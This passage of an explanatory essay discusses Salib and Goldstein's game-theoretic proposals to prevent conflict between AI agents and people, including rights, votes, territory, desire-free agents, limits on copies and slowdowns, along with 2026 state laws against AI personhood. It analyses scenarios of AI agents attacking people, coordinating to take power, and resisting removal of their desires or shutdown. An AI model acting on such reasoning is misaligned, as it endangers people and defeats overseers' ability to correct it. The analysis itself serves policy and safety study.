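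In a simple extension to many agents, peace depends heavily on what one agent can do alone. Suppose 1,000 agents each independently have a 99.9 per cent chance of choosing trade. The chance of peace is only 37 per cent if a single attack would end trade for everyone, but peace is almost certain if an attack needs hundreds of agents to succeed. The agents that prefer to trade would also have a reason to help people stop the others.

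The two sides may also depend on each other before anyone grants any rights. Suppose an attacker would destroy so much of what it needed that victory was worth only 2,000. Each side would then do better to ignore a peaceful opponent and get 3,000, so the original game would be a stag hunt even under present law. This works only if the dependence is mutual. If victory was still worth 5,000 to the AI, it would attack whatever people did, and people who realised this would attack too. An AI system that relies on its developer for chips and repairs might therefore be peaceful at first and become dangerous as it found other suppliers.

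Repeated dealings could build trust, but *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* identifies several obstacles. Even developers can't see what an AI system is trying to achieve, the system has no reason to believe that people care about its welfare, and it has no recourse when people break their word. A right to sue would address only the last obstacle.

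### Votes and territory

Goldstein would go further and give agents a role in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the *democratic peace*, the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. Citizenship might also weaken premise 5, because agents that identified with France or Brazil would be less likely to unite behind an AI government. He also suggests building agents in many different ways, because agents that think differently would find it harder to coordinate.

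Giving agents the vote would be a problem because they can copy themselves. In a country with 50 million human voters, a million agents whose number doubled every month would be in the majority within six months. A constitution could limit agents to, for example, 15 of every 100 seats in parliament. But if those 15 members always voted together, they could pass any law with the support of 36 of the 85 human members, or 42 per cent. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes. They point out that foreign companies can rely on their contracts and property in countries where they have no vote, because governments benefit from the trade.

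Goldstein's other main proposal is to give AI a territory, such as Antarctica. Its border would be a clear limit, which helps enemies keep a war small. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish "price lists" for war. Each human city might be paired with a group of AI computers that people would destroy if agents attacked the city. These proposals would mostly limit the damage from a war. A territory would also mean that people could no longer switch off the agents there, so people would give up one of their main advantages for a border that the agents might not respect.

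### Building agents without lasting wants

If agents wanted nothing, people would not need to offer them anything in return for cooperation. Drexler's services, which do a limited task and then stop, are one way to build such agents, and their main cost is supervision. Suppose that dividing work into limited tasks and checking the results adds 10 per cent to a delivery company's costs. A company with a 5 per cent profit margin could not afford this if its rivals didn't do it, but it probably could if the law required all of them to. Firms that sell AI companions would lose more from using such agents, because many of their customers want a friend who cares whether they come back.

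Competition would also reduce some of the risk. Owners don't want workers that demand wages or resent being switched off, so they have a commercial reason to remove the needs most likely to cause disputes. They have much less reason to remove persistence and ambition, which make an agent better at running a business but also harder to stop. The market could therefore produce agents that never complain but refuse to abandon a task. Developers would also need a better way to leave needs out, since they now train assistants largely on human writing.

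The timing of this design choice also matters. Building a new agent without certain desires threatens nobody, but removing desires from an agent that already has them counts as an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game, and the agent might resist if it could.

This approach conflicts with Goldstein's, because he wants agents to be more like people. If agents had bodies, territory and civilians, they and people could agree to spare the same things in a war. An agent that wanted nothing would have no use for any of these, or for a bank account. If the law gave it rights, they would in practice belong to whoever gave it instructions.

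### Fewer copies or slower progress

Governments could instead make premise 1 less likely to hold by limiting the number of agents, which would also reduce the competition for resources in premise 3. Denying agents a right to copy themselves would not be enough, because companies make nearly all the copies today. A government would have to require licenses to run agents or limit the supply of AI chips. If each of 100 million agents did $20,000 worth of work a year, halving their number would mean losing $1 trillion worth of work a year.

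Chips are fairly easy to count because few factories can make their parts, but better software lets the same chips run more agents. If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed stock of chips could run nine times as many agents after two years. Any country that rejected the limit would also gain a larger workforce, and perhaps a larger army, than its rivals.

Slower progress would instead weaken premise 4 by reducing the sudden shifts in power that make promises hard to trust. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months. If a treaty allowed only one doubling a year, progress would be about a third as fast, and patients would wait longer for any cures that AI discovered.

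If AI companies agreed to slow down, one that secretly kept to the old pace would, after a year, have agents that could handle tasks four times as long as its rivals' agents could. Companies would be strongly tempted to cheat, and cheating would be hard to detect because AI abilities are becoming harder to measure. A slowdown would therefore need inspections that competing countries trusted. Even a slowdown of a few years would be useful, since developers could use the time to learn how to build agents without dangerous motivations.

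### Law and opinion in 2026

Several American states are moving away from rights for AI. Idaho passed the first US law against AI personhood in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota and Utah followed, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed a law in April 2026 that excludes AI from legal personhood, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

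The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. A proposal in Washington state was mainly a response to a city's decision to give a river legal rights, but it also listed AI and the weather among the things that could not have legal status.

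Others share the Oklahoma sponsor's worry about blame. According to The Regulatory Review, critics have argued that companies use uncertainty about AI consciousness to deflect oversight. An A-corp would partly address the worry about blame, since it would always have a human owner whom a court could hold responsible. But according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*, Ohio is considering a bill that would deny AI systems legal rights as managers, property owners and spouses, which might also rule out A-corps if it passed.

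Contract and property law in the United States is mostly state law, so these statutes could block the rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend. The statutes would stop agents from buying up land, and they do no harm if agents never develop needs. But if agents do develop needs, the statutes would leave them with the payoffs of the first game, in which both sides attack.

The Regulatory Review mainly criticises the laws and bills for having no expiry date and not requiring legislators to look at new evidence. It suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding about AI minds trigger a review. For preventing war, evidence about behaviour would be a better trigger for a review, because an agent that reliably fights to stay switched on is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.
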